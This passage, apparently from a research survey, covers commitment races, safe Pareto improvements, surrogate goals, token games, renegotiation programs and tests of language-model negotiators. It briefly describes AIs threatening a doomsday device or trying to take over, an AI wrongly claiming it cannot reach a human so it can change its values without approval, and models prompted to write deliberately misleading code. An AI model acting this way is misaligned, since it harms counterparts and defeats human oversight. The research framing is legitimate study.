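In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky said that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. Under graded refusal, an agent that thinks 50 is fair accepts a demand for 60 with probability just under 5/6, however early the other side committed to it.

In the 60% example, this response means that locking in earns less than 50 against an agent that waited, and 0 against one that also locked in. If every agent that waits responds this way, agents have no reason to race to commit first.

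Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably cope, but doubted that the first powerful AIs will be that rational. Most theories of rationality that experts could supply today recommend the best reply to what others have already done. An AI might also pick up this habit early, perhaps because it works well in settings with no other agents. By the time such an AI could redesign itself, it might already be caught in a race to commit first.

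Yudkowsky had said what to do in one game, but Wei Dai had tried on and off since 2009, without success, to turn that kind of reasoning into a general decision theory. Dai also thought it plausible that everyone simply tries to win the races to commit first as cleverly as they can.

Another answer is that an opponent can bargain over the standard of fairness as well as the split. Suppose Bob thinks he deserves 60, and his program penalises anyone whose idea of a fair split differs from his, with larger penalties for larger differences. Alice's best reply to this program is to adopt Bob's standard, even though her own program is meant to make him adopt hers. Yudkowsky responds that an intelligent agent would refuse such terms, so Bob would gain nothing from the extra sophistication. That's true, but if Bob has already committed, Alice still loses whatever the deal was worth to her by refusing.

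How much this matters depends on how many agents always give way. As with the doves in the ultimatum game, even a small minority of them can make it profitable to lock in a demand for 60, unless the other agents refuse that demand more often.

Kokotajlo also sees reasons to expect fewer such agents over time. Agents that have dealt with others before tend to develop defences against exploitation, and once most have them, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it.

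### Deciding as if you had not looked

If learning about an opponent can hurt an agent, the agent could be updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

In a standard illustration, a stranger asks you for $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the stranger pays you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying on heads is worth (1,000 − 100)/2 = $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays when it sees heads, even if it never promised to.

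Suppose A sees that B has locked in 60. If A considers only the consequences from that point on, it accepts, because 40 is better than 0. If A is updateless, it follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw the lock. Some of the agents A could have met are readers, which lock in only if A's policy makes that profitable, and the rest lock in 60 without reading A's policy.

| A's policy towards a locked-in 60 | Payoff to A against a reader | Payoff to A against a blind opponent |
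|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 40 | 40 |
| Accept with probability just under 5/6 | 50 | about 33 |
| Always refuse | 50 | 0 |

Graded refusal is better here than always refusing, and better than always accepting if at least 40% of the agents A could have met are readers. If each side loses 100 in a clash, A should accept with probability just under 15/16, and the 40% threshold rises only to about 47%.

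This explains how an agent can sensibly refuse a deal that is better than nothing without having committed in advance. It also means the agent needn't foresee every kind of pressure. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that updatelessness may prevent commitments that are simply ill-considered, provided agents can act updatelessly and prove it to others. In Kokotajlo's example, the agent that had never thought of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could ask how it would have treated that solution if it had thought of it, and might then avoid the war.

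But critics say that this only moves the problem to A's prior beliefs, because the 40% threshold depends on what A believed about other agents before it met any. Two updateless agents also have to choose their own demands, and neither lets its demand depend on the other's, so they are again playing Chicken simultaneously. Each will take the risk if it thought beforehand that the other would probably swerve. In the 60% example, if both agents put q below 0.2, they both lock in and get nothing.

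If A ignores everything it learns about B, it can't avoid a clash that it sees coming, but if it reacts to everything, B can steer it. Even thinking about what B is likely to do gives A information about B, so A would have to decide how much to think before it has thought much. If A decides early to stop updating, it in effect makes many commitments at once, when it may understand very little. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

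An agent that commits fully based on its early beliefs risks ruinous conflicts when those beliefs are wrong, while one that always adapts may gradually lose its resources to others. It isn't clear which would do better in the long run.

### Preparing before the bargaining starts

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) treats the timing of commitments as a choice that agents make repeatedly. It splits an encounter at a time T, when each agent first knows which single program the other has committed to. The programs bargain only after T. Before T, an agent can take three kinds of action, in any order.

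An agent can commit either to a complete program or to limits on the program it will use later. Alice might commit never to accept less than 50% and leave everything else open. She might also hand her later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or put strong norms of impartiality into a published specification that others can audit. Bob may not learn of her commitment immediately.

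She can open or close an information channel, such as a server both sides trust, through which she would learn what Bob has committed to.

Finally, she can prepare, by thinking about strategy or by developing better ways to commit. At first she may only be able to lock in a fixed demand, but with better verification tools she might be able to prove that she will follow a conditional policy.

This difference in ability is the reason to close a channel. Suppose Alice wants to use graded refusal but needs another week before she can prove that she will. Bob may lock in 60 today, expecting her to see it and give way. If he can verify that her channel is closed, he knows his lock can't influence her and has less reason to make it. A driver in Chicken can similarly put on a blindfold, which makes it pointless for the other driver to throw out the steering wheel.

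Bob may have already committed, or may close his own channel for the same reason. Alice would then commit without knowing about a demand she could have accommodated.

Opening the channel also has a risk, because Alice can demand more from Bob if he looks before he commits. Even if she couldn't write a program whose demand depends on whether he looks, she could watch the server and lock in a high demand once he had looked. A shared registry of commitments would therefore help more if neither side could tell whether the other had consulted it. But a closed channel deters the other side only if they can verify that it's closed, so a registry that hides whether anyone has looked can't easily provide that deterrence too.

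The model doesn't assume that agents commit simultaneously, hold accurate beliefs about each other, keep the same abilities throughout or agree on a decision theory. That makes it more realistic than the standard program game, but its predictions are less precise. It describes what agents can do before they bargain, but not how likely they are to clash. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that only two of them interact at a time, which leaves out reputation. Nor does it represent the choices of the developers who build the agents, so a designer has to add those.

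### Committing early, late or in part

The best reason to commit early is to influence agents that haven't committed yet, so an agent gains little by keeping a policy of graded refusal secret until a dispute begins.

Some good deals are also available only for a limited time. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while they share the same uncertainty. It therefore rejects the common view that lasting agreements should always wait until people know more. For instance, two companies that don't know which of them will need the data centre more next year might both gladly agree now to give the busier one extra time. Once they know which one that is, the other has no reason to sign.

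Early commitments can also help limit damage from later conflicts. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

The reasons to wait apply mainly to fixed demands. An agent that locks in a demand for 60 needs an accurate guess about q, and its guess is worst at the start, when it knows least about the agents it will meet. Waiting may also let it replace a crude demand with a conditional policy. The risk is that another agent may commit first. If that happens, A gets about 7 less under graded refusal than it would by giving way, but the policy discourages agents that can read it from committing first.

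A partial commitment can capture much of the benefit of an early one with less risk. If each agent commits only to a minimum of 45, they can still agree on any split from 45–55 to 55–45. If both demand 60, no split satisfies them. A minimum of 45 also stops a hardball program from proving that it can take everything.

The minimum should be low enough to allow for honest disagreement about fairness. In the data centre, the four standard rules give A at least 6.4 and B at least 6. If the agents adopt those figures as their minimums, they can still reach any agreement that one of the four rules recommends. Below the minimum, the program can use graded refusal instead of refusing outright, so that it can sometimes still reach a deal with an agent already locked into a higher demand.

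The program also needs a rule for revising its commitments, since its designer may have overlooked a reasonable standard of fairness. If it can revise them whenever it would benefit, they don't bind it, and opponents will push for revisions. A separate module could judge a counterpart's proposed standard on general grounds, such as whether it treats both sides alike, without seeing what the counterpart has committed to or how much the program would lose by refusing. The program could then accept a standard its designer hadn't thought of, but a counterpart couldn't change the module's answer by committing first.

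## Limiting the damage when agents fail to agree

Minimum demands and graded refusal make clashes rarer, but agents that commit without seeing each other's programs can still make incompatible demands. A designer can also try to make those clashes less damaging. This is hard because each side is willing to compromise partly to avoid that damage.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies owners who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each owner tells its representative to play as well as it can. The owners could instead agree on different instructions, such as limiting the representatives to certain moves and changing how they value the outcomes. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if it leaves every owner at least as well off as under the default, however the representatives would have played.

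### Why an SPI needs no standard of fairness

In the earlier example of two countries disputing a territory, war is worth 0.7 to country 2, which is stronger and wins with probability 0.8, and 0.1 to country 1. Instead of fighting, they could draw lots, with an 80% chance that country 2 gets the whole territory and a 20% chance that country 1 does. The draw is worth 0.8 to country 2 and 0.2 to country 1, so both do better than in a war, whatever each thinks it deserves, as long as they agree on the odds. Single combat between two champions is an old version of the same idea.

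The lottery could still change the negotiations. A weak country 2 wins a war with probability 0.3, so war is worth 0.2 to it and it accepts an offer of 0.2. The lottery would be worth 0.3 to country 2, so it would refuse that offer, and country 1 would get 0.7 instead of 0.8. The countries must therefore also commit to accepting and refusing the same offers as they would without the lottery. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the general approach as making conflict less damaging while bargaining as if it were as damaging as before.

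Formally, let p be the pair of programs the agents would have used, and let f be a rule that turns p into a new pair, f(p). The rule is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) for a set of program pairs if each agent gets at least as much from f(p) as from p for every p in the set, and at least one agent gets more for some p in the set.

The coin toss in Chicken fails this test because it leaves a driver who would have got 5 by daring worse off. The drivers can agree on it only if they share some view of what would otherwise happen. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that the drivers may have no idea how the game would go, and that each has a reason to claim the other would have swerved. An SPI improves on each possible outcome, so nobody has to say which one would have happened.

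### Surrogate goals

The earliest form of the idea deals with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

B threatens to send junk traffic unless A accepts (4, 7), although sending it would reduce B's own payoff by 1. As before, A gives in with probability just under 7/8 and suffers the harm the rest of the time.

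A's owner now makes A dislike something harmless, such as a red square on the data centre's status page. Posting the square lowers B's payoff by 0.9. A responds to a threat to post it exactly as it responds to a threat of traffic. B does better to threaten the square, because the threat works equally well and carrying it out lowers B's payoff by less. The table gives A's average payoff, measured by what its owner originally cared about.

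| Harm to A from the traffic | B threatens traffic | B threatens the red square |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 40 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 400 | −46.5 | 3.5 |

A is as easy to threaten as before and gives in almost as often, but when it refuses, its jobs aren't harmed. The threat now demands less of the threatener, which makes threatening slightly more attractive, so A should give in 87.3% of the time instead of 87.5%.

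A only has to respond to threats as if it had a new goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a policy *concession-equivalent* if the agent is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its real goals. B has to believe that A's policy meets this condition, because an A that secretly doesn't care about red squares would ignore the threat. If B has doubts, A can choose a surrogate that takes B far fewer resources to threaten, to compensate B for the risk.

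The scheme can fail if A misjudges how much B would lose by carrying out a threat. If B would lose only 0.5 from the traffic, it will keep threatening traffic. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information among the main obstacles. A surrogate goal also does nothing against an agent that committed to its threat without reading A's policy.

It also matters whether A's demands are set before or after it adopts the surrogate goal. If A adopts the goal first and then sets its own demands, it already dislikes red squares and so has something to lose from a threat. If the owner sets the demands first, knowing that any threat will target red squares, the owner can make reckless demands. B may foresee this and refuse to switch its threats to the surrogate.

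### Token games

A token game works for both sides at once and covers ordinary disagreements as well as threats. Each player privately writes down a symbol, then both reveal their symbols at the same time. The symbols mean nothing by themselves, but the players have already signed a contract that sets what they will do for each combination. Sauerberg and Oesterheld introduced the method in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) and extended it in a later paper.

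The main example is Chicken with one extra move. Player 2 can concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never concedes, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, more than any other outcome, and a contract that includes payments can make use of that outcome. In the token game, the symbols are "Dare" and "Swerve", and the contract turns every original payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5.

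| Symbols (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

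Each player now loses 2 instead of 9 in a clash, and no outcome is worse for anyone. A player who is sure of getting 5 by daring still expects 5, so even two overconfident players can agree to this change.

The contract sometimes requires a crash because it has to leave the players' incentives unchanged. In the original game, compared with daring, swerving gains a player 10 if the other dares and loses 2 if the other swerves. The token game halves these figures to 5 and 1, so in either game a player should dare only if the chance that the other dares is below 1/6. Both games therefore have an equilibrium in which each player dares exactly 1/6 of the time, but the average payoff there is 3.83 in the token game, up from 2.67 in the original.

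The argument assumes that players never choose a move that another move always beats, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is plausible for careful reasoners, but a language model might well treat a move called "Dare" differently from the same move labeled with an arbitrary symbol.

The same reasoning helps a third party that sets the rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who must decide which of two games Alice and Bob will play, without knowing which equilibrium they would reach in either. A data centre operator is in this position when it designs a negotiation procedure for its customers.

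### Why the data centre needs an outsider

Token games don't help with every dispute. An outcome on the Pareto frontier can't improve for one player without getting worse for the other, so the contract must leave it unchanged. The contract transforms each player's payoffs by a linear rule, such as 0.5v + 2.5, and a linear rule that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged. In the data centre, all three arrangements are on the frontier, so an ordinary token game changes nothing.

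Payments in dollars relax this condition. The contract then has to preserve only the shared schedule, (8, 6), which has the highest total. But 8 lies between A's lowest payoff, 0, and its highest, 10, so a line that passes through 8 and raises A's lower payoffs must lower the 10. B has the same problem with its 6, so again no improvement exists.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside bettor. A and B sign a contract to run the shared schedule, which earns $14, whatever happens. They then bargain with tokens exactly as they would have bargained over the arrangements, and the result decides only who gets the money. If they agree on priority for A, A gets $10, B gets nothing and $4 is left over. If their demands clash, both get nothing and $14 is left over.

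Before bargaining, the agents sell the right to any machine time they leave unused, so a clash no longer leaves the machines idle. A buyer who expects a clash 20% of the time, and the shared schedule otherwise, would pay up to $2.80, or $1.40 for each agent. The agents keep this money however the bargaining goes, so they have the same reasons to compromise as before.

A and B must not make any other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no influence on the bargaining. An escrow service should also hide the price until the end, because the price would reveal what the buyer expects the agents to do. Unlike the agents, the buyer is making an ordinary bet and can lose money. With such a buyer, an SPI exists in nearly every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

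### How often these methods work

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods that don't need an outsider on random two-player games. They generated 50,000 games of each size from 3 by 3 moves to 9 by 9, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each method, they checked whether an SPI existed and computed the largest average gain in the players' total payoff, treating every outcome that sensible players might reach as equally likely. In the table, games with no SPI count as zero gain.

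| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on one fixed outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Agree on one fixed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| New instructions for representatives | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| New instructions, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game, players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

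Payments make by far the largest difference, but only when combined with tokens. The 46.3% includes the 33% of all games in which the token game with payments can benefit only one player and leaves the other no better or worse off. Both players can gain in only about 13% of games. A player who gains nothing has no strong reason to sign, and might ask for something in return.

Often several SPIs exist, and the players prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the *SPI selection problem*. It repeats the original dispute on a smaller scale, because players who can't agree on an SPI are left with the original game. Payments increase the possible gains but also make disagreement more common. Among the games where both players could gain from tokens with payments, the players disagreed about the best SPI in 63%. With new instructions for representatives and no payments, they disagreed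 in only about 3%.

The figures are for random games, and real negotiations aren't random. Almost half the random games may offer an SPI through tokens and payments, but the data centre dispute, which is quite ordinary, offers none. A designer can check a particular game quickly with standard software, because finding the best token game is a linear programming problem. Finding the best instructions for representatives is much harder in general.

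### Better than which alternative?

An SPI makes everyone better off than they would have been by default, but a player might do better still with a different commitment. In Chicken, player 1 could reject the token game, commit to daring in the original game and hope that player 2 swerves. If player 2 did, player 1 would get 5, compared with an average of 3.83 in the token game if both play the mixed equilibrium. The definition of an SPI compares the token game only with letting a representative play Chicken as it sees fit, not with every other commitment player 1 might make.

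The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Oesterheld with pointing out this gap in the justification for SPIs. One response is to choose the SPI first and leave every other commitment for later. Player 1 can then still commit to daring, but only inside the token game, where a clash does less damage. A player might therefore prefer to decide in that order, but isn't obliged to. A more ambitious response is to look for an SPI that improves on any programs the agents might have chosen, including stubborn ones.

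### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such an SPI from programs that can read each other. Each program contains a complete default program, which may be as aggressive as its owner likes, and a proposal for what to do if the defaults clash.

```
program(other):
    if other is not a renegotiation program:
        return my_default(other)
    result = outcome of my_default against other's default
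    if my_proposal(result) == other's proposal(result):
        return my part of the proposal
    return my part of result
```

The proposal must be at least as good for both agents as what would happen if they failed to agree without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an extreme example. Two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Both can keep these demands and also propose that, if they fail to agree, each will try to take over without using a doomsday device. That outcome is still terrible, but it's better for both than the device going off.

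In the meeting example from earlier, two assistants running stubborn code propose different slots, and both principals get 0. If both programs propose the third slot whenever this happens, each principal gets 1.

Each agent has a reason to add a proposal on its own initiative. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, the defaults decide the outcome as before. If the proposals match, both agents gain. This argument assumes that nobody punishes an agent merely for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider that reasonable because, apart from offering to renegotiate, the program treats its counterpart just as its default would.

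The selection problem returns here, since the proposals must match exactly. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap, choosing one that no other outcome there beats for both agents. If the sets don't overlap, the default result stands.

The agents have to share the selection rule, but they should have little reason to fight over which one to use. An agent that dislikes a rule can change its set so that the rule leads to the same outcome as the rule it wanted.

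### A guarantee without agreement on fairness

Sets make it possible to prove a guarantee based on the worst payoff each agent gets in any outcome on the Pareto frontier. In the meeting example, this is 1 for each principal, the payoff from accepting the other's favourite slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents have individual reasons to use programs that together guarantee each of them at least this much. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as a guarantee that no agent does worse than it would by conceding fully.

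The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agents know each other's payoffs, can use lotteries, and choose their programs independently.
- Each program is binding, and the other program can read it exactly.
- If agents add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the selection rule would have picked, the rule doesn't then pick something worse for anyone.
- No agent expects others to become less accommodating because it renegotiates or adds the outcomes described below.
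- An agent adds an outcome to its set if doing so costs it nothing.

The proof shows how to extend any program. In the meeting example, suppose the first assistant's program would end in a clash worth (0, 0). The assistant adds every outcome in which its own principal gets at least 1 and the other principal gets exactly 1, from (1, 1) to (3, 1).

1. These outcomes give the other principal no more than it could have had by conceding fully. The other assistant therefore has no reason to hold out for them.
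2. If the other assistant's set contains none of them, nothing changes.
3. If it does contain some, each is at least as good for both principals as the old result, and so is whatever the selection rule now picks.
4. The first assistant therefore never loses by adding them, whichever program it faces. By the same argument, the second never loses by adding the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3).
5. If both do this, their sets overlap at (1, 1), and neither principal can end up with less than 1.

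The first assistant's set has to depend on the other program. If the assistant accepted (1, 1) from everyone, the selection rule might pick that outcome even against an opponent that would have settled for (2, 0.5). The assistant also shouldn't add anything more generous. If it added (1.5, 2.5), an opponent willing to accept (3, 1) would have a reason to withdraw (3, 1) and wait for the better offer.

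The proof guarantees only this minimum, and for some beliefs no better guarantee is possible. For example, if the assistants renegotiate over many rounds and each expects the other to offer almost everything in the last round, both make only tiny concessions while they wait. They finish barely above (1, 1), even though every round improved on the one before.

### What this guarantees in the data centre

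In Chicken without the extra move, the worst payoff on the frontier is 1 for each driver, so the theorem guarantees each at least 1 instead of a crash worth −9. In the data centre, the frontier runs from (10, 0) through (8, 6) to (0, 8). Each agent's worst payoff on it is 0, which they already get when talks fail. The theorem would protect them from B's junk traffic, which leaves them at (−4, −1), but it wouldn't guarantee them a deal.

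This is because the theorem has to allow for an opponent that demands everything. A and B demand much less. A holds out for the Nash point, (8, 6), and B for the egalitarian point, (6.4, 6.4). If B conceded fully to A's actual demand, it would get 6. If A conceded fully to B's, it would get 6.4. Each program can use these figures to write its set:

- A accepts any improvement on the fallback that gives B at most 6.
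- B accepts any improvement on the fallback that gives A at most 6.4.

The best outcome in both sets is (6.4, 6), which the agents can reach with the lottery described earlier. Armstrong's rule, which gives each side what the other thinks it deserves, leads to the same outcome. But it replaces bargaining, whereas these programs bargain first and use the sets only if their demands clash.

The theorem itself would guarantee (6.4, 6) if the agents had already ruled out any agreement worth less than 6.4 to A or less than 6 to B, as they might with the minimum demands discussed earlier. The frontier would then run only from (6.4, 6.4) to (8, 6), where A's lowest payoff is 6.4 and B's is 6. Partial commitments can therefore raise the payoffs that renegotiation guarantees.

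Like Armstrong's rule, this outcome also has the weakness that B loses nothing by demanding more. A could limit B to 5.9 in its set, so that B would lose a little in a clash.

### Does cheaper failure encourage higher demands?

An SPI keeps everyone's demands the same, but owners may choose different demands once they know it will protect them. Similarly, drivers with good insurance may take more risks.

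In Chicken, this can leave both drivers worse off. Suppose both know that the payoffs from a crash will be replaced with (1, 1), and nothing else changes. Daring now gives a driver 1 if the other dares, the same as swerving, and 5 if the other swerves, when swerving would yield only 3. Neither has any reason to swerve, so both dare and get 1, whereas they averaged 2.67 in the original game's mixed equilibrium. The token game keeps daring risky to avoid this result.

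B might refuse to use descending lists because of a similar worry. Suppose B demands (4, 7) and thinks A is 90% likely to give way, so B expects 6.3 on average without renegotiation. With renegotiation, B accepts outcomes that give A at most 4, A accepts outcomes that give B at most 6, and a clash gives them (4, 6). If A is still 90% likely to give way, B's average rises to 6.9. But A now gets 4 from a clash, the same as it gets by giving way, so it may decide never to give way. B would then get only 6, less than the 6.3 it expected without renegotiation.

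B should therefore take part only if A's demands don't depend on whether B takes part. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this *participation independence*. A stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B wouldn't take part. Suppose A demands 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known from the start that B would stay out. A then meets only the looser condition. If B stays out, A's higher demand makes a real clash more likely. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

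The published version of the renegotiation algorithm offers the guaranteed minimum to any program willing to renegotiate, including one that raised its demands because of the offer. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that this invites exploitation. The natural fix is to withhold the offer from programs that bargain harder against renegotiators. This looks straightforward, but the Center hasn't yet confirmed that the proof still works with this change. Until it does, the guarantee is best read as a strong argument, not a finished result, for agents that respond to each other's guaranteed minimums.

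Even the repaired version might not deter every agent. Some agents may set their demands using crude information, such as whether a counterpart renegotiates at all, because they fear that reading its code in detail would expose them to manipulation. They could refuse to renegotiate and demand more from agents that do.

Participation independence is also hard to verify unless A's demand is a fixed line in a short program. Surrogate goals may avoid this problem if A's owner leaves all the bargaining to A, because B might then need to check only that A's goals have changed. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this as an open question. It also reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds when agents commit at different times.

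### Early decisions that rule SPIs out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, but isn't confident enough to rely on this. An early commitment can make an SPI impossible. An agent that has bound itself to carry out its threats in full, with no exceptions, can't later replace them with something harmless.

Sensible safety rules can have the same effect. Suppose developers prohibit an AI from changing its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting away from what they intended. If a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give approval, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human. This exception is risky because the AI might wrongly conclude that it cannot reach anyone, or might call some other change a surrogate goal. Developers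 could avoid relying on the AI's judgement by approving a surrogate goal in advance.

Agents can also lose their counterparts' cooperation by waiting too long, as when an owner fixes an agent's demands before giving it a surrogate goal. But pressing agents to delay every commitment could also delay the commitments that support SPIs.

The precautions are easy to build into the bargaining program. Its designer can fix the demand in a separate line that doesn't refer to renegotiation, and have the program check for a mutually better outcome before it carries out any threat or treats a clash as final. A counterpart can read both parts. If the counterpart has no renegotiation code of its own, the program does what it would have done without the precautions.

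## Testing bargaining agents, in pairs and in large groups

A counterpart can read the precautions in a short program, but the code alone won't show how often the whole agent reaches a deal or how good its deals are. The owner has to run the agent against others to find out.

### What to measure

The rate of agreement is easy to measure but can be misleading. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had language models negotiate in groups of five. GPT-5.4 Mini, with its reasoning turned off, reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but in 68% of those agreements a party accepted less than its minimum. With reasoning on, the figures were 95.5% and 15%. Tests should therefore first check whether the agent ever accepts a deal worse than its fallback.

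*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) scores agents on their share of the gains and on how often they close a deal. It keeps formal offers separate from the conversation, so software can log every offer and refusal without interpreting prose. Weaker models improved only on valuable items, where the range of acceptable prices is so wide that a poor strategy does little harm. A good test therefore includes cases where only a narrow range of prices suits both sides.

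Agents can also agree on deals that fall short of the Pareto frontier. Adding up the two sides' losses would require a common scale of payoffs, so the tester can instead measure how far both agents' average gains could grow, in the same proportion, before they reached the frontier. In the data centre, Armstrong's rule always produces a deal, worth (6.4, 6). The frontier point in the same proportion is about (6.74, 6.32), so the agents lose 5% of what they could have had. When A proposes and B uses graded refusal, they average (6.4, 4.8), which is 80% of the shared schedule's (8, 6), so they lose 20%.

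Each side's payoff should appear next to that figure, for both role assignments, because swapping the roles made a large difference in Stastny and colleagues' experiment.

A short script is enough to simulate a hardball opponent. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) tests a freight broker's agent against a scripted "Hardliner". Its concessions follow a cubic curve, so halfway through the negotiation it has made only an eighth of them, while a cooperative carrier has made half. The Hardliner walks away if the broker hasn't moved 60% of the way by round 8. The opponent's payoff matters as much as the agent's own in this test, because graded refusal works only if the Hardliner earns less than it would have by making a fair offer.

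The last check is whether the agent follows the policy it shows to others. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a rule-based agent for a bargaining competition, whose conduct anyone can check by replaying its games through the published rules. If a policy involves chance and the log omits the random draws, the tester has to estimate probabilities, which takes many trials. Against the junk-traffic threat, for example, A should give in slightly less than 7/8 of the time. With 20 trials, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish 85%, which deters the threat, from 90%, which rewards it. With 1,000 trials, the error is about 1 point. It is much easier to put the probability in code that everyone can read.

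### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play the program game by writing programs in Python.

The researchers first tested whether models understand such code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they also replaced all other names with random strings. Reasoning step by step helped a great deal, raising the score of Mistral Small, a much weaker model, from 40% to 80% on the original code.

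These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. But the task was also easier than reading a bargaining policy, since it involved only one simple opponent. Models made more mistakes on programs that act randomly, as graded refusal does by design.

The researchers then had copies of Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs for two games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The other game was the Coin Game, where a player gains 1 by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 if the other player takes it. Each pairing had ten independent runs. In each run, the models wrote new programs ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. Each program played for ten rounds.

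Some models were told simply to maximise their payoff. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive wherever it helped, including by writing code designed to mislead whoever read it.

The deceptive agents gained little from it. They made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to write feints with any frequency, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. Both they and the plain payoff maximisers exploited the cooperative agents, though only moderately. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' previous programs. (GPT-4o sorted the programs into these categories, so the counts depend on its judgement.)

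Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable. Duclaux and colleagues' populations of fixed programs nearly always ended in cooperation, but none of those programs were written to deceive.

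This experiment supports conditional commitments less than it first appears to. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round of writing, and much less afterwards. The models still adapted to each other between rounds, but their programs came to rely on the history of play, as tit for tat does. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition. Neither game involves a dispute over the split, and the setup guarantees that the displayed code is the code that runs.

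*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests a weaker kind of inspection, in which each agent sees only a score for how similar it is to the other agent. The agents typically defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but cooperate more as the score rises.

### Ultimatums, contracts and threats

Most experiments on bargaining between language models don't let the agents inspect each other. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models playing the ultimatum game reject low offers, as people do, unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons with human players and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. In one of the ultimatum studies, models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution, where the responder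 accepts any positive amount. A new prompt or a model upgrade could therefore remove the refusals that protect an agent's owner from low offers.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a test closer to a commitment race. Two players simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. The paper also includes two versions of Chicken, one with a much worse payoff for crashing. Comparing them shows whether a model becomes more careful as the stakes rise. The paper's finding that cooperation varies between providers and generations is a reason to repeat these tests whenever the owner changes the underlying model.

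Binding agreements greatly help agents cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Under one arrangement, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose full plan was public. Under another, they could sign contracts that transferred payoffs between them depending on their actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which to use.

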